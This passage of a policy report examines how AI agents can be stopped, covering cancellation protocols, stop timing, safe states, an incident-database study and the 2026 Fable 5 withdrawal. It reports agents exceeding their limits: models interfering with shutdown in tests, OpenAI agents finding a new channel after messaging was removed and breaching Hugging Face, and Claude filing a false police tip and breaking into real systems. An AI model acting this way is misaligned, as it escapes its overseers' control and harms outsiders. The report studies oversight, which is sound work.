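If the firm's agent later tries to cancel, the broker's server "will attempt to cancel the task, but success is not guaranteed", according to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. The server returns the task with its updated status, or an error if the task can no longer be cancelled. Under the specification, sending the request twice has the same effect as sending it once, so a clerk can safely press the button again.

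The sender learns more under A2A than under MCP, but it can't verify what it is told. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The sender sees the task's status but not the other agent's tools, model or plan. If the broker's agent reports "canceled", the firm can't tell whether every underlying job has ended.

Ghumare also notes that, by default, a request doesn't return until the work finishes or needs further input. A program that uses the default may not have the task number it needs to cancel the task, and would presumably have to look it up in the other agent's task list first.

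#### Interrupting a hosted agent

Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes an interrupt command for provider-run agents. The call returns as soon as the command is queued, so a successful reply doesn't mean the agent has stopped. If the model is in the middle of an answer, it stops immediately, but tool calls that are already running can delay the rest of the stop.

Once the interrupt takes effect, it appears in the session's event stream, and the session normally reports that it's idle. The reported reason is the same as when an agent finishes its work, so a business has to look for the interrupt in the stream to tell whether the agent finished or was interrupted.

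According to Anthropic, the interrupt goes to every agent in the session whose thread hasn't been archived, unless the business names one agent. But it doesn't end background workflows. A workflow can keep the session running, so the session may never report that it's idle. A session can also report that it's idle while a workflow is still open.

OpenAI's narrower command, *Cancel a response*, lets a developer cancel a model's answer only if the developer requested it in "background" mode. The reply lists the answer's status as cancelled. Cancelling does not stop a tool call that the customer's own program is already running.

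The stop button a user sees may have even less direct control over the work. When someone presses stop on an agent in the workplace chat service Slack, Slack halts any text the agent is streaming into the conversation and notifies the agent's software, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*. That software must then stop the agent's work. If its developer handled the notice badly, the user sees the text stop while the agent keeps working.

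Some designs give the sender more information about what happened after a cancellation. The Agent Client Protocol (2026), a standard that connects coding agents to code editors, has an optional cancellation feature, finalised in June 2026, that lets the receiver reply with a partial result or a standard "cancelled" error. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page on cancelling long-running operations, describes cancellation as best effort only, but customers can check whether the operation stopped or finished anyway. An explicit answer seems clearly better than silence for anything that moves money.

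### Stops that don't need the agent's help

Most of these cancellations rely on the software to cooperate. But some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop has to work without the agent's cooperation.

Anthropic's hosted service doesn't quite meet this standard for background workflows. Before archiving or deleting a session, Anthropic tells businesses to message the agent asking it to stop its workflows, or to wait until they end. If a business does neither and tries to archive an idle session, the attempt may end the workflow or fail with an error. This is reasonable for routine cleanup but poor in an emergency, because an agent that a fraudster has hijacked may ignore the message, and waiting lets the workflow finish.

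A spending cap looks like a better way to stop an agent. Workflows pause when a session reaches its budget, and no message to the agent restarts them. A business can lower the cap partway through to any amount above what the session has already spent, so setting it a few cents above that should pause the work soon afterwards, whatever the agent is trying to do. This works only if the business set a budget when it created the session.

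The helpers share the main agent's credentials, so the bank can also lock them all out of the baker's account by refusing a single credential.

### How many payments get through

The time a stop takes to work has four parts:

**Time to effect = detection + decision + propagation + the longer of (remaining credential life, duration of actions in progress)**

Detection lasts from the first bad payment until a person or software notices it. Decision is the time it takes to choose a stop and order it. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach the software that enforces it. After that, the agent may keep paying until its credential stops working and its last action in progress finishes. Multiplying the total time by the payment rate gives the number of payments made after the first bad one.

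Suppose the agent sends the stranger $20 from the baker's account every 30 seconds, which is two payments a minute. The model requests payments in batches of twenty, and the program takes ten minutes to send a batch. The figures below are invented for illustration, and all the times are in minutes:

| Who stops the agent, and how | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Credential life left | Actions in progress | Total time | Payments |
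|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider blocks the API key | 45 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 71 | 142 |
| Firm disables the agent's identity but leaves its bank token | 20 | 5 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 66 | 132 |
| Firm also revokes the bank token | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 54 |
| Baker's bank refuses the credential | 30 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 42 | 84 |

The baker loses between $1,080 and $2,840, depending on who acts and how.

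The provider's row includes ten minutes for actions in progress because a full batch of payments may be waiting in the program, and blocking the API key does not stop them. In the last two rows, the queued payments fail because their credential no longer works, so only the order that the bank is already processing remains.

The firm's two rows differ by a single step. If the clerk doesn't revoke the token, the agent runs for another 39 minutes and makes 78 more payments. That difference is larger than the one between the firm and the bank.

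The provider comes last here mainly because it's slow to recognise the fraud. But even if it noticed and decided instantly, its stop would take eleven minutes and let 22 payments through. Cutting the switch's propagation time from a minute to zero would prevent only two payments in any row.

The ranking depends on the assumptions. Revoking the token takes the firm seven minutes once it notices the problem, so it beats the bank's 42 minutes if it notices in under 35. It might do so on a weekday, but over a weekend the bank would probably be much faster. When several parties act separately, the baker's loss depends on the first stop to take effect, which is a decent argument for letting more than one of them act.

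The formula also assumes the agent keeps a steady pace and has only one way to pay. If the agent finds a second credential for the account, or a scheduler restarts it with a fresh token, the payments continue after the calculated time. The firm should watch the account for a while before treating the total as final.

### What a safe state could mean

A fast stop may still leave the firm's records in a mess. The EU's AI Act doesn't define "safe state", but an engineer could define one fairly concretely for the invoice agent.

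**Halting between transactions.** Each payment might have four steps:

1. The program records that it is about to pay an invoice, and gives the payment a unique reference.
2. It sends the order to the bank with that reference.
3. It records the bank's answer.
4. It marks the invoice as paid.

The safe places to halt are before the first step and after the last. If someone shuts down the server between steps 2 and 3, the firm won't know whether the payment went through, and the program may pay the invoice again when it restarts. The unique reference can prevent this, because the bank can reject a second order that carries the same reference, or the program can use it to check the first order with the bank before sending another.

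If an agent is stopped halfway through updating forty suppliers' details in the firm's accounting database, the database can discard the partial update and restore the earlier version, provided the developer grouped the changes into one transaction. Money that has left the account is harder to recover. The firm can ask the recipient to return it or the bank to try to recall it, but the recipient may refuse, and a fraudster will refuse. It therefore makes sense to have the agent do the reversible steps first and make payments last.

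**Keeping the logs.** In Anthropic's hosted service, archiving a session preserves its history, while deleting it permanently erases its record, events and sandbox but leaves the credential vault intact. A clerk who deletes the session in a panic would therefore destroy the evidence of what the agent did without removing the bank credential.

#### When a sudden stop does more harm

Perez contrasts an escalator, which needs only one button, with a process plant, where operators have to shut things down in sequence. Even on an escalator, a sudden stop can injure riders.

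An agent that runs a restaurant's payroll is more like the plant. Suppose it has moved $30,000 into a payroll account and paid 25 of the 40 staff when a clerk notices that the payslips have the wrong logo. If she shuts down the server, 15 people go unpaid, and the restaurant may have to compare its records with the bank's to find out who they are. Letting the agent finish the last 15 payments would have harmed nobody, and she could have fixed the logo afterwards.

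With the fraudulent invoice, however, a fast, untidy stop is better than a slow, orderly one, because letting the program finish its batch could cost the baker another $400.

A well-designed stop can avoid most of this conflict by blocking the next irreversible step at once and cleaning up afterwards. The invoice agent would immediately hold every payment it hasn't sent, then wait for the bank to confirm or reject the one it has already sent. It would save its log, cancel its helpers and scheduled runs, and give the clerk a list of the invoices still due. The firm should set a deadline for these steps, since the agent itself may be faulty. If it hasn't finished within two minutes, the clerk can revoke the bank token, shut down the server and sort out the books by hand.

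## Who notices the danger, and who has stopped harmful systems so far

Nobody can stop an agent until someone notices a problem. In three of the four invented cases for the baker's invoice agent, noticing the fraud took longer than everything that came after it. Real figures are scarce, but Perez has studied whether and how harmful AI systems of all kinds came to a halt.

### What halted 241 systems

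The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit that collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models had to answer three questions:

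1. Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents where it wasn't, which left 1,213.
2. What stopped the system, if anything did?
3. Was a stop feasible, and if there wasn't one, what was missing?

Where the models disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80% of the total. The other 241 break down as follows:

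| Code | What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A technical cutoff inside the system, in real time | 32 |
| A2 | A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A3 | A platform or cloud company cutting the system off | 34 |
| A4 | A court order | 41 |
| A5 | An order from an agency or government | 58 |

Code A1, the closest thing to a kill switch, was the least common. Courts and agencies together account for 99 stops, which is many given how few AI laws provide for a stop. They often relied on more general powers. California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company, in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

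The codes don't help much in choosing between a model provider and a deployer, because A2 covers both. Microsoft, which took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages, had both roles. There's also no code for end users, so it isn't obvious how to code Summer Yue's dash to her Mac mini.

The line between a stop and a late reaction is unclear too. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service days after one hit a child is recorded as "no stop". But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop. Both companies acted after the injury and prevented the next one, so it's hard to see why the two cases are classified differently.

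### A missing power or a missing switch

In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, a stop was available. Perez counts a stop as available if someone could have pressed a switch or used a legal power. In the other 632, a stop was possible but unavailable, because nobody had built the technology or nobody had the authority to require its use. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle.

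Legal authority to stop the system was missing in 506 of those 632 cases, and the technology to do so was missing in the other 126. One of the 506 is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of deciding whether to do so.

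The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This is weak evidence for building better switches for cloud-hosted agents, because only six of the 30 systems were software agents, too few to support a conclusion. The rest were 15 vehicles, eight robots and one other system. A car that can't recognise a lorry against a bright sky needs better sensors, which has little bearing on an invoice agent that already depends on an API key its provider can revoke.

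Perez's totals include 120 agentic incidents, 38 of which ended in a stop. If a stop was possible but absent in 35 of the remaining 82, then an available one went unused in 47, a figure the study doesn't discuss. So in agentic incidents, people failed to use a stop more often than they lacked one. Most of these incidents involved physical harm, so the figure may not carry over to software, but it suggests that building more switches would solve only part of the problem.

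Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines pose greater risks. Another possible reason is that their failures are easier to notice, since a car on the wrong side of the road is much more obvious than a biased score.

#### How far to trust the numbers

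The two models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Much of the disagreement was about companies that could have switched off their own system but had no legal duty to, because one coder might count that stop as available and another might not. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models' answers matched, and changed five.

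The finding about legal authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez had the models treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. A reader who thinks the real obstacle is that platforms can't reliably screen for such material could call those cases technical, which would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that the classification has this much effect. For questions about agents that pay bills, it's probably best not to rely on the legal share at all.

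The data are also subject to reporting bias. If a bank quietly blocks an agent's strange payment, no journalist writes about it and the database is unlikely to include it. The true share of dangerous systems that someone stops may therefore be well above 20%. But less visible harms go unreported too, so nobody knows how far off the figure is. The data also end in May 2026, so they miss that summer, when agents caused several of the best-known incidents so far.

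Perez doesn't report who noticed each problem, which is the study's biggest gap for this report. The coding scheme has a field for who triggered the stop, but Perez didn't score it separately. Two incidents from July 2026 give some idea of who might notice such problems.

### Hugging Face stops an unknown attacker

OpenAI had the first clues in the Hugging Face case. According to its technical report, agents in its tests were communicating in unexpected ways as early as May, and agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems in early July. Fortune (2026) reports that the company then removed the agents' ability to post messages to each other, but they found another way. Their attack on Hugging Face began a few days later.

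The first recorded action was on 9 July, and the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring linked several warning signs and raised the alarm. Staff then closed the way in, removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials, all without knowing whose agents they were dealing with. The company still didn't know which model was behind the attack when it published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

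Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion before anyone had publicly identified the provider. This is good evidence that whoever controls a system should be able to shut an agent out of it without asking permission. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, so it couldn't have stopped the agents if they had moved on to another company.

It's also an AI company with a security team, yet the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day, but a bakery has no security team or alerts of this kind.

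During Hugging Face's investigation, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters correctly flagged the material as dangerous but couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, on their own machines. If the refusal had included a way to reach a person at the provider, it might have been the start of a warning system.

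### A false tip in Philadelphia

The second incident did far less damage but took much longer to discover. On the night of 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on random web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Claude filled it in, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

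Anthropic disclosed this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions. The company found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine or ten to tell the police. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though it was closer to twelve weeks.

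Anthropic ran the model and the test, so it didn't need a customer to tell it what had happened. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their records but didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them. The tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective. The police haven't explained why, but the spam filter seems to have limited the harm more than anyone's monitoring did.

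A stop button would have been useless by September because the agent had submitted its only form months earlier. Requiring it to ask before submitting any form would have prevented this. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but didn't prohibit submitting ordinary forms. The company has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it's satisfied that its monitoring catches this kind of behaviour.

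Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Still, it had held the January transcript for about seven months before anyone noticed the break-in, so a provider may have all the evidence of harm and not know it.

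Danger is easier to notice for whoever runs a small number of agents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs and reported in August that the model had gone beyond the test's intended scope in nine of them, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic responded in October with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute was in roughly the position of a deployer, and 43 runs are few enough for a person to read. An accounting firm with one invoice agent could review its runs in a similar way.

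### What each party can see

| Party | What it sees | What it usually misses | What it can stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and answers, from many customers | Whether anyone wanted the action, and what happened afterwards | The model's answers, or the whole run if it hosts the agent |
| Deployer | The agent's logs, and business results such as complaints and late payments | The same fault at other firms | The program and its credentials, if it controls them |
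| End user | Effects in her own accounts | The cause, and what the agent will do next | The agent's access to those accounts |
| Outsider | Damage to its own systems or records | Whose agent it is, or that it's an agent at all | Access to its own systems |

Who notices first depends on the kind of harm. A provider has the best chance of spotting an attack spread over many accounts. In the case of the baker's flour money, the supplier could easily notice first because he knows he hasn't been paid, though he isn't a party to any of the agent's contracts. The firm's logs might show a successful payment, and the provider would see an ordinary request.

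Users notice danger quickly when they're watching the agent, as experienced Claude Code users often are, but the baker would notice only if she checked her bank balance at the right moment.

### Whether the warning reaches anyone

The flour supplier can phone the baker, who can phone her bank and the accounting firm. This is slow, but everyone has somebody to call. The process is most likely to fail at the firm over a weekend, because the baker has no good way to contact the model provider directly.

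A provider, or a deployer that runs its own agent, can act on a warning without contacting anyone outside the organisation, but internal delays may still slow its response, as they did at OpenAI in September.

Outsiders are in the worst position to get an agent stopped. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement because it didn't know which company to contact. The Philadelphia police never noticed the agent in their case, so they couldn't have complained about it. Perez's proposed duty to maintain a stop at every halt site wouldn't have helped either of them find out whom to call.

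Agent IDs, which Chan and colleagues propose, could help when the deploying business is honest. If an agent's traffic identified the firm responsible, a shop that received 400 identical orders could contact that firm. But an attacker would leave the ID out, and agents that have escaped from a test can't be relied on to carry one.

For those cases, it might work better if every large provider had a 24-hour emergency desk that accepted reports from anyone. A victim would send the times and network addresses of the suspicious activity, and the provider would search its own records for a match. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which should have given such a desk plenty of evidence to search with. Providers would have to check the reports, or people would use the desk to halt a rival's agent. The desk also couldn't stop an attacker running an open-weight model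 on private machines.

### The data that would settle it

All of this rests on a handful of incidents, and the two described most fully here began in AI companies' own tests, where no paying customer was involved. To find out who should hold the stop button, researchers would need a few hundred incidents involving ordinary cloud-hosted agents, with a record of:

- who noticed first, and how long after the first harmful action;
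- whether that person could stop the agent, and if not, how long it took to reach someone who could;
- who controlled the model, the program and the credentials;
- which stop worked, and what kept running afterwards;
- how many stops prevented harm, and how many turned out to be mistakes.

They would also need to know how many agents were running without trouble, which no incident database records. Most of this information already exists but is private. Providers know which accounts they suspended and why, and banks know which payments they blocked. Both could share it with a regulator or a research group without naming customers, much as airlines report near misses.

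An easy first step would be to review the 38 agentic incidents that ended in a stop and record who raised the alarm in each.

If end users noticed problems first but then spent hours trying to reach someone, that would favour giving them their own stop button, or at least a phone number that somebody answers. If providers usually had the first warning but delayed acting on it, a duty to act within a fixed time would help more. If most of the harm came from agents that somebody could already stop, the priority would be to name one person who has to press the button. Perez's 47 unused stops are weak evidence for this last possibility.

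## What a mistaken or overbroad stop costs

The more people who can stop an agent, the more often someone will stop one that was doing nothing wrong, or stop thousands of others along with the intended one. The best-documented example is from June 2026, when a US government order about foreigners led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

### The Fable 5 withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

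On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies had also called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides describe that Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Both accounts could be true. The models stayed up past the 90-minute deadline.

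Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off all users, who lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Its other models kept working.

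The government's case is known mainly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so the administration didn't see the others as national security threats. Officials also thought that Anthropic had brushed off a serious warning. They were already wary of the company because they had learned a couple of weeks earlier that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat, a stop that affected only that customer.

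Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws. In later tests, several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

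Anthropic seems to have the stronger technical argument, though much of the evidence is its own and the government hasn't published any. But *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic had described its new models as unusually dangerous, then said that the bypass revealed nothing special. Both claims can be true, because a jailbreak can unlock a model's ordinary skills without its most dangerous ones. Still, an official who heard this explanation over the phone on a Friday afternoon might understandably not have been reassured.

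In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi says there was no jailbreak, only the instruction "fix this code", but he still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He thinks the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference if it asserts an emergency, and that people should examine its reasons afterward. That deference seems about right for the first night but much less so by the second week.

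The models came back in stages:

- On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.
- On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

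By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement still inconveniences users slightly.

### What customers lost

Fable 5 was down for almost nineteen days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work had stopped mid-task, and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Some companies lost a lot of capability. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code. The model finished in a day, whereas Stripe's engineers would have needed more than two months without it.

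Ordinary subscribers also lost ten of the fourteen days in which Anthropic had offered Fable 5 at no extra cost on several paid plans, until 22 June. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for another week, capped at half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit, and then charged for it.

For more routine work the damage may have been slight. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* describes how the company's scheduled agents moved automatically to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. If a run fails, the software records the failure and skips that cycle, and the customer's website stays up. Cosmic is advertising its own product, but it recommends that most customers stay on Opus 4.8 even now that Fable 5 is back, which suggests they hadn't lost much.

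The research firm Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* notes that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Few businesses can have come to depend on it in that time. If the order had come a year after the launch, the same nineteen-day suspension would probably have done far more damage.

The order also took a defensive tool away from people who were fixing the kind of flaws the government was worried about. Institutions in about fifteen countries had used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

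The withdrawal may also have pushed customers towards models that nobody can withdraw. Shares in the Chinese company Knowledge Atlas rose more than 30% the following Monday, though it had also just released a new model. Gordon reports that Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter, a popular service that gives access to many models, so the withdrawal can't explain much of their popularity. Price explains more of it, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

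David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected a "chilling effect" on research, in which a company such as OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. Such an effect is hard to measure, and some people would count it as a benefit.

### Accounts suspended by mistake

The Fable 5 withdrawal was public, but a customer who loses an account through a provider's error may have to work out alone what happened. Two well-documented cases come from Google's older services, and an agent that depended on either account would also have stopped.

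In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members. According to Google, its staff had left a setting blank when they created the service, which gave it a one-year term, and an automatic process deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google sent warnings only before deletions that a customer had requested. UniSuper didn't need to appeal, since Google admitted the mistake and its engineers helped with the repair. Even so, members couldn't get into their accounts for about a week, and the recovery relied on backups, including some with another company.

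An individual customer had a much harder time. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and two days after he took them, Google notified him that it had disabled his account. He asked for a review, and Google turned him down without further explanation. The police investigated and found no crime. He appealed again with the police report, but Google still didn't restore the account. He lost his email, his photos and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number.

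UniSuper was a large customer whose problem was in the news, and it had the attention of Google's engineers, while the father had only an appeal form. A small accounting firm that loses its AI account would probably be closer to the father's position, since Anthropic and OpenAI also handle appeals against bans through online forms. If the firm has two hundred invoices due on Friday, winning an appeal the following Wednesday won't help much.

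### When a stop is worth its cost

Someone who notices a possible danger rarely knows whether it's real. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of stopping. Doing nothing leads to an expected loss of *p* × *H*, while stopping costs *C* either way. Stopping is therefore the better choice if:

***p* > *C*/*H***

The figures here are illustrative:

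| Stop | Cost (C) | Harm prevented (H) | Worth it if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user halts her own agent | $50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| A provider withdraws a model from everyone | $10 million | $5,000 | Never |
| A provider withdraws a model from everyone | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |

At the 1% threshold, a user can stop her agent a hundred times at $50 each and break even if only one of the dangers is real, because she has spent $5,000 to prevent a $5,000 loss. The model-wide stop breaks even against the $100 million harm if one alarm in ten is real, but the nine false alarms cost $90 million, and most of the people who pay were never in danger. After three or four false alarms, many customers would presumably have left for a provider that doesn't use model-wide stops.

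*H* has to be the harm that the stop would prevent, which may be much less than the harm people fear. If withdrawing the model would prevent only half of the $100 million in harm, because some attackers would switch to another model, the threshold doubles to 20%.

This was the real disagreement between Anthropic and the government. If other public models could do everything the jailbreak revealed, removing Fable 5 prevented almost nothing, and even certainty about the jailbreak wouldn't have justified it. If the jailbreak gave attackers skills that only Mythos had, *H* could have been enormous, and a small probability would have been enough to justify the removal. Anthropic's tests could settle much of that question, but the company reported them after the models had gone offline.

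The cost of a stop also grows with time. Suppose the $10 million covers twenty days at $500,000 a day. If the $100 million attack would probably come today or not at all, a one-day pause is worth it when the probability of an attack is above 0.5%. People can use the day to test the claim and then decide again. A longer stop needs better evidence, and a lack of evidence is harder to excuse because people have had more time to gather it.

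#### When someone else pays

The calculation assumes that whoever decides cares about all of *C* and *H*. A holder who looks only at its own share will use a different threshold. Suppose the agent that pays the baker's invoices might lose $5,000, and stopping it would cost $50 in total. The shares are again invented:

| Who decides | Share of the $50 cost | Share of the $5,000 harm | Stops if the probability is above |
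|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every cost | $50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| Baker | $10 | $2,500 | 0.4% |
| Accounting firm | $39 | $2,500 | About 1.6% |
| Model provider | $1 | $0 | Never |

The baker stops the agent a little too readily, because the firm does most of the extra work, while the firm waits a little too long. The provider would lose only a dollar in fees by stopping the agent, but it never does so because it loses nothing if the money goes missing. If a lawsuit or bad publicity would cost the provider even $100, its threshold would drop to 1%.

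An official who can order a model-wide stop is in the opposite position to the provider. She pays none of the $10 million, but she'll get much of the blame if she does nothing and an attack follows. So she has a reason to stop the model on weak evidence and little reason to restore it quickly.

### Safeguards and their limits

On paper, the June order covered only foreign nationals, but it affected everyone because Anthropic couldn't tell them from other users. A narrow order is therefore useful only if someone has already built the means to carry it out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI developers and their customers need to consider checks on users' nationality. Nationality checks would make a similar order less disruptive for Americans, but every user would have to prove who they are. They also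 wouldn't have made the jailbreak any less dangerous, since it works just as well for an American criminal.

A stop aimed at the dangerous activity is usually better than a broader one. Anthropic's new classifier works this way, but the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably fine, and it gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. The trade-off is the same as for stopping an agent, but on a much smaller scale. A needless refusal delays a programmer by a few minutes, so it can make sense to refuse many harmless requests to catch one dangerous one.

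Mishcon de Reya says Fable 5 was withdrawn at a few hours' notice, with no transition period. Even an hour would help an accounting firm, which could finish the payment it's making and list the invoices still due. But a thief could use the same hour to steal more. A provider could reasonably give notice when it retires a model or acts on an order like the one in June, and give none when it blocks an account that is attacking someone.

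Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of the security concern and that the government's letter gave no details. Publishing a working jailbreak would be reckless, but officials could have given the company a written finding in confidence. Without one, Anthropic had to infer which report the order was based on before it could start fixing the problem.

Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it's drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

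- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

These would make it easier to estimate *p* and *H* before anyone withdraws a model. But a score from the companies that sell the models shouldn't be final, and a government would want to run its own tests.

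Anthropic had the staff and contacts to negotiate the models' return, including through meetings with the Commerce Department and the CIA. Its customers, who suffered much of the harm, took no part in those talks. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company a formal appeal but would also leave its customers out. Review also needs to be quick. A decision within a day might save the accounting firm's payments for that week, but after a month it would only establish who had been right.

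Keeping a second model in reserve is probably the cheapest protection for a business. Routing services send each request to whichever model suits the customer's priorities. In a demonstration for Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), a reporter was using a DeepSeek model within 30 seconds. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends the same precaution against a government-ordered shutdown.

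A company can connect a second model in seconds, but finding out whether it pays invoices correctly takes much longer. Gartner advises companies to choose a substitute based on each task's risk rather than rely on the provider's automatic choice, and to pause any task for which lower quality or different safety behaviour would be unacceptable. The accounting firm might let a weaker model sort incoming invoices but not send payments.

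A backup model can also keep a dangerous agent running after a justified ban. A developer can reduce this problem by having the program switch models when the provider reports that a model is unavailable, but halt and call a person when it reports that the key or account no longer works. This can help with most businesses, though it won't restrain criminal ones.

**Manual fallback.** Gartner warns that some work may have to "fail back" to humans because no other model is good enough. That is possible only if someone still knows how to do the work. The firm could keep a list of payments that can't wait, such as wages and rent, and have a clerk make them by hand one afternoon every few months to stay in practice. During a stop, the clerk still couldn't get through two hundred invoices, but could pay the baker's staff.

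Backups helped UniSuper more than any appeal could have. Most of these precautions also help more than an appeal, and a business can take them without persuading its provider or the government. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, also urges organisations to have a plan before any shutdown.

### Who is liable

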